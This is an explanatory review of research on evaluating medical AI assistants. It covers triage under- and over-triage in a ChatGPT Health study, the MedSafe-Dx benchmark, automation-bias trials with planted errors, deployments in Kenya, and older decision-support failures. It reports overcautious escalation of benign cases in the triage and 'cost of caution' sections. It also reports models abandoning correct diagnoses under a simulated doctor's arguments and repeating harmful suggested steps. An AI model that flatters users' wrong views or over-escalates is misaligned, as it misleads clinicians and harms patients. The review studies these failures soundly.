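Advice about urgency can do harm by recommending less urgent care than the patient needs (under-triage) or more (over-triage). This advice may be the most important part of an answer to someone at home who has to decide whether to go to hospital.

The best-known test of this is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which Ramaswamy and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* on February 23, 2026. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, had launched that January. The researchers wrote 60 scenarios and ran each in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race and insurance coverage and whether someone played down the symptoms. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the service handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well but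 under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care.

The exact figure, 51.6%, comes from very few cases. In their replication, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that an emergency department visit was the only acceptable answer in just four of the 60 scenarios. Two were about asthma attacks and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each scenario had 16 versions, which gave 64 answers. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of them, 28 of the 32 about asthma (88%) but only 5 of the 32 about ketoacidosis (16%). Neither percentage is much evidence of how it triages emergencies in general.

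The form of the answer matters too. The original prompt made the service choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and told it to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the standard version of each scenario to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in four formats. These are the results for the four emergencies:

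| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 20.8% |

Every answer counted in the 50% was graded C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The models had typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The graders chose C because the scale had no level for same-day care, so the 50% is weaker confirmation of the original result than it appears. The models' advice still depends on the patient following it correctly, and ketoacidosis can worsen within hours, but it is much safer than telling the patient to wait two days.

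Models can also score better in free text than in multiple choice. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. A tester who uses only one format could therefore badly overrate or underrate a model.

The replication doesn't rule out problems with ChatGPT Health, because the researchers couldn't test it in their region. They also left the 16 versions of each case out of their main comparison, though the version can change a model's recommendation. In a smaller check on the symptom-only emergencies, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in every version, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 of the ketoacidosis case.

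Doctors may also disagree about the right answer for asthma. Three physicians set the original answers using medical guidelines, but a clinician who checked a sample for the replication did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses. But Mount Sinai reports that in one asthma scenario ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. If it identified those signs, disagreement over the right answer does little to justify its advice.

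OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that the service is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The replication partly supports this reply, since 60% of the free-text answers made the decision to seek more urgent care depend on information the model didn't yet have. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that if the service fails with clean clinical information, it is unlikely to do better with patients' incomplete accounts. Neither study let the patient reply, so neither can settle this. A fair test would script the patient's answers in advance and score the advice at the end of the conversation.

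ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis line to users at risk of suicide. Separately from the four emergencies, the original study found that this alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than in ones where users described how they planned to hurt themselves.

### MedSafe-Dx

Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), released on October 1, covers much newer models. It uses 900 synthetic patients, 640 with a potentially serious condition and 260 with a benign one. The model reads a summary of the symptoms and history, lists up to five diagnoses, and may flag one as concerning. A flag for a serious condition counts as an escalation, meaning the doctor should arrange an urgent referral or a test that a general practice can't do.

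These are some of the results:

| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases escalated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% | 73.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 27.7% | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% | 60.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% | −116.6 |

When serious and benign cases count equally, Claude Opus 5.5 makes the right decision 85% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 does so 84% of the time, but Haiku misses serious conditions about eight times as often. Their scores are far apart because the scoring deducts 7 points for a miss and 1 for a needless escalation. It also deducts 1 for flagging a serious condition other than the ones the case calls for. A perfect model would score 100, and one that flagged every patient as a possible heart attack would score 0.

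Only Llama missed any pulmonary embolisms, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each missed 11 of 25 pancreatic cancers. A model with an overall miss rate of about 2% can therefore still miss one disease dangerously often.

Cortico also tested whether a doctor's mistaken first impression would stop a model from escalating. It gave seven models the same cases with a benign working diagnosis added and found no consistent effect. This is more reassuring than Afolabi and colleagues' experiment, in which models usually chose the wrong answer named in a hint. However, Cortico tried only one wording and could have missed an effect on a single model.

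The history of the benchmark shows why testers should rate the danger to the patient, not the disease. The first version relied on a public dataset that gives each disease a single severity rating. An audit compared the version's labels with a review of the medical literature and found that they disagreed in 37 of 142 cases. The single rating caused 25 of these disagreements. One patient with anaemia had black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, and took a blood thinner, yet the label was benign. According to Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, the review judged that about two-thirds of the answers penalised under the earlier scoring were safe.

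The new labels also have weaknesses. Two AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote the reference judgements used to check the labels, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft the rules. All three finished in the top four. Clinicians are still checking the ratings. Cortico set aside cases with no clear answer, and these were harder. In the audit, 27.0% of the models' answers to them were unsafe, compared with 14.8% for the cases it kept. The summaries also contain no vital signs or test results, so in the worked case a model would not be given the heart rate or oxygen saturation.

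Cortico also has a commercial interest. Van Oyen (2026), who runs the company, acknowledges in *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem* that it sells software for the kind of triage being tested, and that its assistant for clinicians uses GPT-5.6 Terra. The company has published its cases and scoring rules, so others can check the arithmetic. The results are useful for comparing how models trade misses against needless escalations, but they can't show how often a model would miss a serious illness in a real clinic.

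### The cost of too much caution

An assistant could avoid every miss by sending every patient to hospital, but most of those patients would gain nothing and some would be harmed. A CT scan of the lungs exposes the patient to radiation and to a contrast dye that can cause allergic reactions. It may also reveal a harmless spot that leads to more scans or a biopsy. A false warning can frighten someone using an assistant at home into spending a night in an emergency department, taking up staff time that sicker patients need. Doctors who receive many needless warnings may start to ignore all warnings, including correct ones.

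ChatGPT Health made milder errors of this kind. It sent no patients without an emergency to the emergency department, but it told 64% of those who only needed to rest at home to do something more, such as book a doctor's appointment, according to Healthcare Brew. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Girish Nadkarni, as saying that the service often both overestimated and underestimated how long a patient could wait. These opposite errors would partly cancel out in a single average.

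NOHARM penalizes needless care only lightly. Wu and colleagues asked the physicians to consider medical harm to the patient, not cost or burden on the health system. Many wasteful tests therefore received ratings of 4 to 6, so they count as neither omissions nor commissions and have only a third of the weight of a mild error. If the first assistant in the example above added three such tests to its plan, its weighted precision would fall only from 97% to 94%.

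MedSafe-Dx penalises needless escalation, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Cortico based its ratio of 7 to 1 on the triage literature, which tolerates under-triage of about 5% and over-triage of about 35%. These limits reflect what health systems have been willing to accept, and Cortico makes clear that the ratio doesn't measure harm.

The proportion of patients who are seriously ill also changes the result. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have a serious condition, and the models make errors at the same rates as in the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 would miss about one of the 50 and needlessly escalate 263 of the other 950, so only about one in six of its escalations would be justified. Claude Haiku 4.5 would miss seven or eight but needlessly escalate only 161. Under Cortico's penalties, Haiku would now score better than Opus, because the benchmark gives serious and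 benign cases equal weight, while benign cases are 19 times as common in this clinic.

Few doctors would accept six or seven more missed serious illnesses to avoid about 100 needless escalations. Opus would be the better choice for this clinic only if a miss were at least 15 times as harmful as a needless escalation. A clinic choosing an assistant should therefore look at the two error rates separately, estimate how many of its own patients are seriously ill, and decide how many needless escalations it would accept to avoid one miss.

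## Testing doctors and patients using the assistant

Testers score the severity of an error as if someone will carry out the assistant's plan exactly as written. But a doctor may notice that the CT scan is missing and order it anyway, or may read an excellent answer and ignore half of it. Testers therefore have to study people using the assistant to find out how many of its errors, and how much of its good advice, reach patients.

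Tests of doctors or patients using an assistant can give very different results from tests of the model alone. In a randomised trial published in 2024, GPT-4 did very well on diagnostic cases by itself. But doctors who could consult it did not score significantly better than doctors with ordinary reference materials, according to a summary by Bokov and colleagues.

### Why an incomplete answer is harder to catch than a false one

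Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in doctors using clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts that in 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military and explained the bias as a problem of attention. People can't check everything, so they tend to give less attention to work that a machine seems to be doing well.

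Omissions are especially hard to catch. A doctor can check an invented temperature of 39°C against the chart in seconds, but has to read the whole record to be sure nothing is missing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. Wu and colleagues warn that once doctors trust an assistant, an incomplete answer "looks identical to one that is comprehensive".

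Some false statements are just as hard to check. To find that "no history of blood clots" is unsupported, the doctor would also have to search the whole record. Fluent, confident writing may make doctors even less likely to try, but the studies covered by *Augmentation or erosion?* did not test this directly.

### A trial with planted errors

A tester can measure automation bias by planting errors in an assistant's answers and counting how many reach the doctors' plans. The doctors need access to the full record, because otherwise they would have no chance of catching the errors, and they shouldn't know which answers are flawed. For the worked case, the tester could randomly give each doctor one of five versions:

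| Version | What the doctor receives | Sign that the error reached the plan |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | The record alone | None planted |
| Correct answer | All six findings, embolism first | None planted |
| Missed finding | The same answer without the hip replacement | A blood thinner with no mention of the bleeding risk after surgery |
| Wrong ranking | The same answer with the COPD flare-up first | No scan of the lung arteries |
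| Unsupported inference | The same answer plus "no history of blood clots" | The doctor repeats the statement without asking the patient |

Each flawed answer contains only one error, so the tester can compare how often doctors catch each kind. Recording whether the doctor opened the surgeon's letter would help separate doctors who didn't check from those who checked and still got it wrong.

The tester needs a group without the assistant because doctors make some of the same mistakes by themselves. Suppose 20% of unaided doctors fail to order the scan, compared with 8% of those who receive the correct answer and 45% of those who receive the wrong ranking. The correct answer then prevents 12 failures per 100 doctors, and the wrong ranking adds 25. If the assistant got the ranking wrong in about 32% of such cases, the benefit and the harm would cancel out (12 × 0.68 ≈ 25 × 0.32). An assistant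 that made the error less often would reduce missed scans overall, though it would still cause some.

The share of flawed answers can also affect the result. Doctors who find mistakes in half of the answers may start checking all of them, but they have little reason to check an assistant that is nearly always right. The tester should therefore give each doctor many cases, most of them with correct answers. The cases must be invented or past ones, since planting errors in current patients' care could harm them.

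### When doctors receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial close to this design, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors were offered the original recommendations, and the other half a set with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

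The doctors who were offered the original recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. They scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the second group scored 73.3%. Half of the second group's cases contained errors. If those errors had no effect on the other half, the drop in the affected cases was about twice as large, or nearly 29 percentage points for the leading diagnosis.

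GPT-4o is an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers planted the errors themselves. A more serious limitation is that every doctor had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. Its averages also combine all the planted errors and don't show whether doctors caught false statements more often than omissions.

In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level without advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

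Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Correct suggestions probably raised the radiologists' accuracy above what it would have been without help, so the harm from wrong suggestions, compared with working alone, would be smaller than these gaps. Rating an image is also a different task from judging a summary of a long record.

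Comparing doctors who use an assistant with an unaided group can change a study's result considerably. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses in some consultations, and ran in the background without showing the doctor anything in the others.

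When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' leading diagnoses matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, all the matching errors might have been attributed to the assistant. Seeing the suggestion accounted for at most 17 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant.

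The assistant helped overall. Doctors who could see its suggestions included the right diagnosis among their first three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% for those who couldn't. The comparison favours the assistant somewhat, because the unaided doctors weren't allowed to look anything up. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

Explanations and citations do not reliably protect against wrong advice. Bokov and colleagues summarise a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied citations with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions unaided, then saw an answer from Llama-4 Scout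 with its sources. The doctors judged whether each source supported that answer and could then change their own.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the assistant. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. When doctors were right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer 23 times out of 25 if they saw no source supporting the assistant, but only 8 times out of 23 if they thought a source did.

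The citations may not have caused all of this difference. The doctors judged the sources after reading the assistant's answer, so those who found the answer persuasive may have been more likely to see support for it in them. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without the assistant, and some doctors would probably have corrected mistakes by thinking again.

### When doctors leave out good advice

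Doctors can also trust an assistant too little. In April 2026 Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study with 101 US doctors, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine, using the original cases from the NOHARM benchmark. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases. They could use the internet and ordinary references but no AI for two cases, a chat assistant running GPT-5.4 for another two, and anything they liked, including commercial clinical assistants, for the last two. The researchers varied the order of these conditions so that practice would not favour one of them, then scored all 606 plans with the answer keys and grader they had used for the models.

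The doctors wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI. Because the researchers assigned the conditions at random, this is good evidence that access to an assistant improves written plans for difficult outpatient cases. But the assisted doctors still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Bokov and colleagues' summary describes a similar pattern in randomised trials published in 2025 and 2026, where access to AI improved doctors' work but didn't reliably make them better than the AI alone.

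The transcripts in Wu and colleagues' study help explain the gap. GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the doctors left out of their plans. If they had added everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's own advice, so the doctors evidently had good ideas that the assistant had missed.

Twenty-nine of the 101 doctors never sent the assistant a message, and conversations averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case. Doctors who used AI outscored those who didn't by a wider margin than in the randomised comparison, but this is weaker evidence because doctors who choose to consult an assistant may also be more thorough in other ways.

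The comparison with AI alone may be a little unfair to the doctors, because the grader was strict about unstated actions and a busy doctor is less likely than a chatbot to write out every piece of follow-up advice. A doctor who omits "return if your breathing gets worse" from a written plan might still say it to the patient. The researchers also didn't plant any errors in GPT-5.4's answers, so the study doesn't measure how often doctors would have followed a dangerous recommendation.

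### When the doctor misleads the assistant

What a doctor types can also change the assistant's answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this with 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They used eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with different reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions.

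Each model first answered from the case alone, then received the case again with notes from a simulated doctor. Expert notes listed the right diagnosis among others. Misleading notes left it out and recommended next steps that an inexperienced doctor might choose, some of which could harm the patient.

With the expert's notes, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this improvement probably came from copying, since the notes contained the diagnosis. The misleading notes lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, but by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and 10.4 for GPT-5 without reasoning. The rate didn't fall for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. The misleading notes also made 13 of the 21 model versions significantly less likely to rank the right diagnosis first.

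Some models repeated most of the harmful steps. GPT-4o repeated about 90% of the steps that could cause severe harm, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting. These percentages count a step if the model recommended it even once in 20 runs, so they overstate the risk in a single conversation. They also include steps that the model might have recommended without seeing the notes. The overlap between Gemini 3 Pro's answers and the harmful steps barely increased after it saw the notes.

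The researchers also had the simulated doctor argue with the models. GPT-4o always gave up a wrong diagnosis when the doctor argued for the right one, but it also gave up a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up a right diagnosis about 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted a valid correction only about a quarter of the time. A hospital that chooses a model because it resists bad arguments may find that its doctors often can't correct it.

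The main experiments used prepared notes and arguments, so they can't show how often real doctors mislead an assistant. In Cortico's test, a benign working diagnosis had no consistent effect on whether models escalated a case, which suggests that the problem depends on the model and the task. The danger is greatest when an assistant repeats a doctor's own diagnosis and the doctor takes it as an independent second opinion. A doctor who asks about a "COPD flare-up" and gets the same diagnosis back may feel more certain without having learned anything. A planted-error trial wouldn't detect this if its answers stay the same whatever the doctor types.

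Lopez and colleagues recommend that doctors ask easily influenced models for a diagnosis before sharing their own. They also found that a note saying the doctor was not confident in their reasoning restored the lost diagnoses in all three models they tried it with. The note less reliably stopped models from repeating the most dangerous steps.

### Patients using an assistant

Patients are less able than doctors to recognise a medical error, and they also decide what to tell the assistant about themselves. Lopez and colleagues cite evidence that a model can do well alone and still fail to help members of the public identify a condition or decide where to seek care.

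A tester can look for the reason a consultation went wrong by giving volunteers a written illness to act out and saving their conversations. If the script includes a hip replacement that the volunteer never mentions, the assistant lacks that clue because it didn't ask. If the assistant correctly recommends the emergency department and the volunteer chooses to wait at home, the assistant failed to persuade them. A control group using ordinary web searches would show whether the assistant improves decisions. However, volunteers aren't in pain or frightened, so their conversations may be calmer and more complete than those of real patients.

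Google has tested AMIE, an assistant based on Gemini 2.5, with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment, then suggested possible diagnoses and sent the conversation to the clinician. The study ran from April to November 2025, and 98 of the patients kept their appointments.

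A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, but never had to. In one conversation, AMIE told a patient that a past operation was still in the future, and the supervising doctor corrected it. The same mistake in the worked case would remove one of the main clues to the clot.

Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed the patients' records to establish the final diagnoses. AMIE had included the right diagnosis in 90% of cases, put it among its first three in 75% and ranked it first in 56%. Other doctors compared AMIE's plans with the clinicians' plans without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

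The results are encouraging, but the study was too small and too selective to establish safety. There were no safety stops in 100 conversations, but the true rate could still be about 3%. Clinic staff had screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Clinicians saw AMIE's list before the appointment, and no test confirmed the final diagnosis in about half of the cases, so AMIE's suggestions may have influenced the diagnosis used to judge them. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, and neither patients nor clinicians saw its full treatment plans, so the study can't show whether AMIE made care better or worse.

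### Results from clinics in Kenya

The Nairobi clinic network Penda Health has produced much larger studies. Its assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes in the background. A green mark means it found no problems, and a yellow one comes with optional advice. A red alert, which the clinician has to read before continuing, means it detected a serious problem. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by a supervised internship.

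*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found that clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

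Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete their notes, and the reviewers could judge a visit only by what the clinician had written. The research team also included employees of Penda and OpenAI.

In early testing, red alerts about gaps in the patient's history appeared too often, so Penda adopted a threshold that tolerated more missing findings. This probably made clinicians more willing to pay attention to the remaining alerts, but some gaps no longer trigger one.

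A randomised trial in the same network provides stronger evidence. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They published the results in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the assistant. The plausible range was from 13 fewer to one more, so the assistant may have a small benefit but is unlikely to have a large one.

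Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes higher when the clinician had AI Consult. Better plans may not have changed what happened to most of these patients, because treatment rarely failed in either group. Two weeks may also have been too short for some benefits to appear.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Most of the advice was sound, so the main problem was probably that clinicians ignored good advice, as in Wu and colleagues' study.

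Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths during the trial to AI Consult. The AI group had 4,693 analysed patients, too few to rule out that the tool causes hospitalisation or death in as many as about 1 in 1,600 patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in hospitalisations and deaths.

Harm from a missing alert would also be harder to trace than harm from bad advice. If AI Consult shows a green mark for a patient with an embolism and the clinician sends the patient home, a reviewer will find no dangerous recommendation to blame. The experts reviewed only cases with red alerts, so they measured something close to precision. To estimate recall, they would also need to review a random sample of visits without a red alert and count the dangers AI Consult missed.

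## How these failures compare with earlier decision support and with doctors' own errors

Hospital software could silently miss a patient's problem long before language models existed, and doctors made similar mistakes before there was any software. To find out what is new about clinical assistants, it helps to compare the kinds of error by what fails, how visible the failure is, whether it repeats identically, how many patients one fault reaches, and who can catch it.

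### Diagnostic programs and symptom checkers

By the early 1990s, companies were already selling programs that suggest diagnoses. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on 105 difficult cases, which ten expert clinicians had written based on real patients. The programs found the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, but on average only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses they listed were relevant. They also left out more than half of the diagnoses the experts considered reasonable, though each program added about two relevant ones per case that the experts hadn't thought of. An accompanying editorial by Kassirer (1994), *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave the programs a C.

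A doctor could easily spot irrelevant diagnoses in a long list, but missing findings were harder to notice. Users had to enter findings in each program's own vocabulary, so the swollen calf would have had no effect if the user left it out or couldn't find a matching term. But the programs produced lists rather than prose, so they had little opportunity to invent details about the patient. Their scores aren't directly comparable with those of current models because the cases and scoring rules differ.

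Symptom checkers brought similar software to patients. *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) tested 23 free checkers with 45 vignettes. They listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and in the top 20 in 58%. They therefore ranked it too low, between second and 20th, in about 24% of evaluations and left it out of the top 20 in the other 42%. They recognised 80% of emergencies but gave the right advice in only 33% of the cases that patients could treat at home, so they tended to be too cautious.

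Symptom checkers were no better on average in 2020 than in 2015. In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022), Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues ran the same vignettes through 22 checkers. Median triage accuracy was 56%, compared with 59% five years earlier, and the checkers missed more than 40% of emergencies, about twice the earlier rate.

Some of the decline came from the choice of apps, since five of the eight checkers tested in both studies had improved. For three apps that gave separate advice for each diagnosis, the later study also scored the advice attached to the first diagnosis, while the 2015 study had used the most urgent advice on the list. This change could only make those apps look less cautious, but it also shows realistically how a ranking error can become unsafe advice. A patient who reads only the first entry, "COPD flare-up", may miss the instruction to go to hospital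 beside "pulmonary embolism".

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from data in their records, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a patient who has the condition higher than one who doesn't. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model.

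In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published the best-known independent test of the model, based on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports the test's AUROC as 0.63. At the alert threshold Wong's team used, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

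One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, and a different time of onset (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The timing matters because a warning is useless once the doctor has noticed the problem. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of infection. A clinical assistant that repeats the diagnosis in the doctor's question has a similar fault.

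The same model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a 2023 study, according to Patel and colleagues' tables. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

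Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The researchers set the threshold in each health system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

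The threshold needed to flag 60% of sepsis patients in advance ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients or get many more false alarms. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so the model would have flagged only about 42% of all cases there in advance (0.70 × 0.60). No model could have given them much warning, but a hospital could easily assume that the 60% includes them.

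Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of only 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model. An Epic spokesperson replied that the review mostly covered first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. That is a fair objection to applying the 0.65 to the new version. But by Epic's own count, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old version in August 2025, so the results still matter for their patients.

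### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Much simpler software can also fail without anyone noticing. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four faults in the alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

One alert reminded doctors to order yearly thyroid tests for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that often affects the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so the alert failed only for new patients, who wouldn't have triggered it for a year anyway. The number of alerts fell so gradually that the fault went unnoticed until February 2013, when one of the researchers happened to use the alert in a demonstration. By then it had failed to appear an estimated 9,774 times.

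Another alert reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead. Someone, apparently by accident, added conditions for sex and smoking status to the rule and left both blank. The software treated the blank conditions as false for every child, so the alert stopped. About 177,000 alerts failed to appear over 850 days, though the number of children affected was much smaller because the same alert can appear several times for one child.

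Users noticed the other two faults almost immediately because they produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, the system recommended a mammogram and a cholesterol test for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other case, a drug classification service failed and began reporting that no drug was an antiplatelet, a class of drugs that includes aspirin. For 19 days, the system recommended antiplatelets for heart patients who were already taking them. This fault closely resembles an unsupported inference, because the software treated a failed lookup as evidence that the patient wasn't taking the drug, just as an assistant may turn a missing entry into "no history of blood clots".

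Other hospitals have had malfunctions like those at the Brigham. In a small survey by the same team, 27 of 29 hospital informatics chiefs had experienced at least one, and none was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. Wright, Ai and colleagues later collected 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites (*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, 2018) and found similar patterns across different organisations and record systems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues described nine more (*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, 2022), again including both false and missing alerts. Organisations discovered the 68 faults mainly through users' reports. Because users rarely notice an alert that doesn't appear, such collections probably undercount missing alerts.

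### Why doctors override alerts

A working alert may not change what the doctor does. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimated from earlier studies that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts. Depending on the study, 3.2% to more than 90% of the overrides were inappropriate. The override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of safety, and only five of the 44 studies reported what happened to patients.

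Many alert overrides are good decisions. HealthExec's *Study*, a news article on research led by Karen Nanji at Massachusetts General Hospital, reports that providers overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts of several kinds. The researchers judged about half of the overrides appropriate.

People often blame inappropriate overrides on alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts after seeing too many irrelevant ones. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined alert fatigue in a way researchers could measure. In one study they discuss, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. If fatigue were the cause, doctors should have dismissed every type of alert about equally often. Doctors may instead have underestimated the danger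 of the interactions, perhaps because the alerts were badly designed. In that case, showing fewer alerts might not help and could hide important ones.

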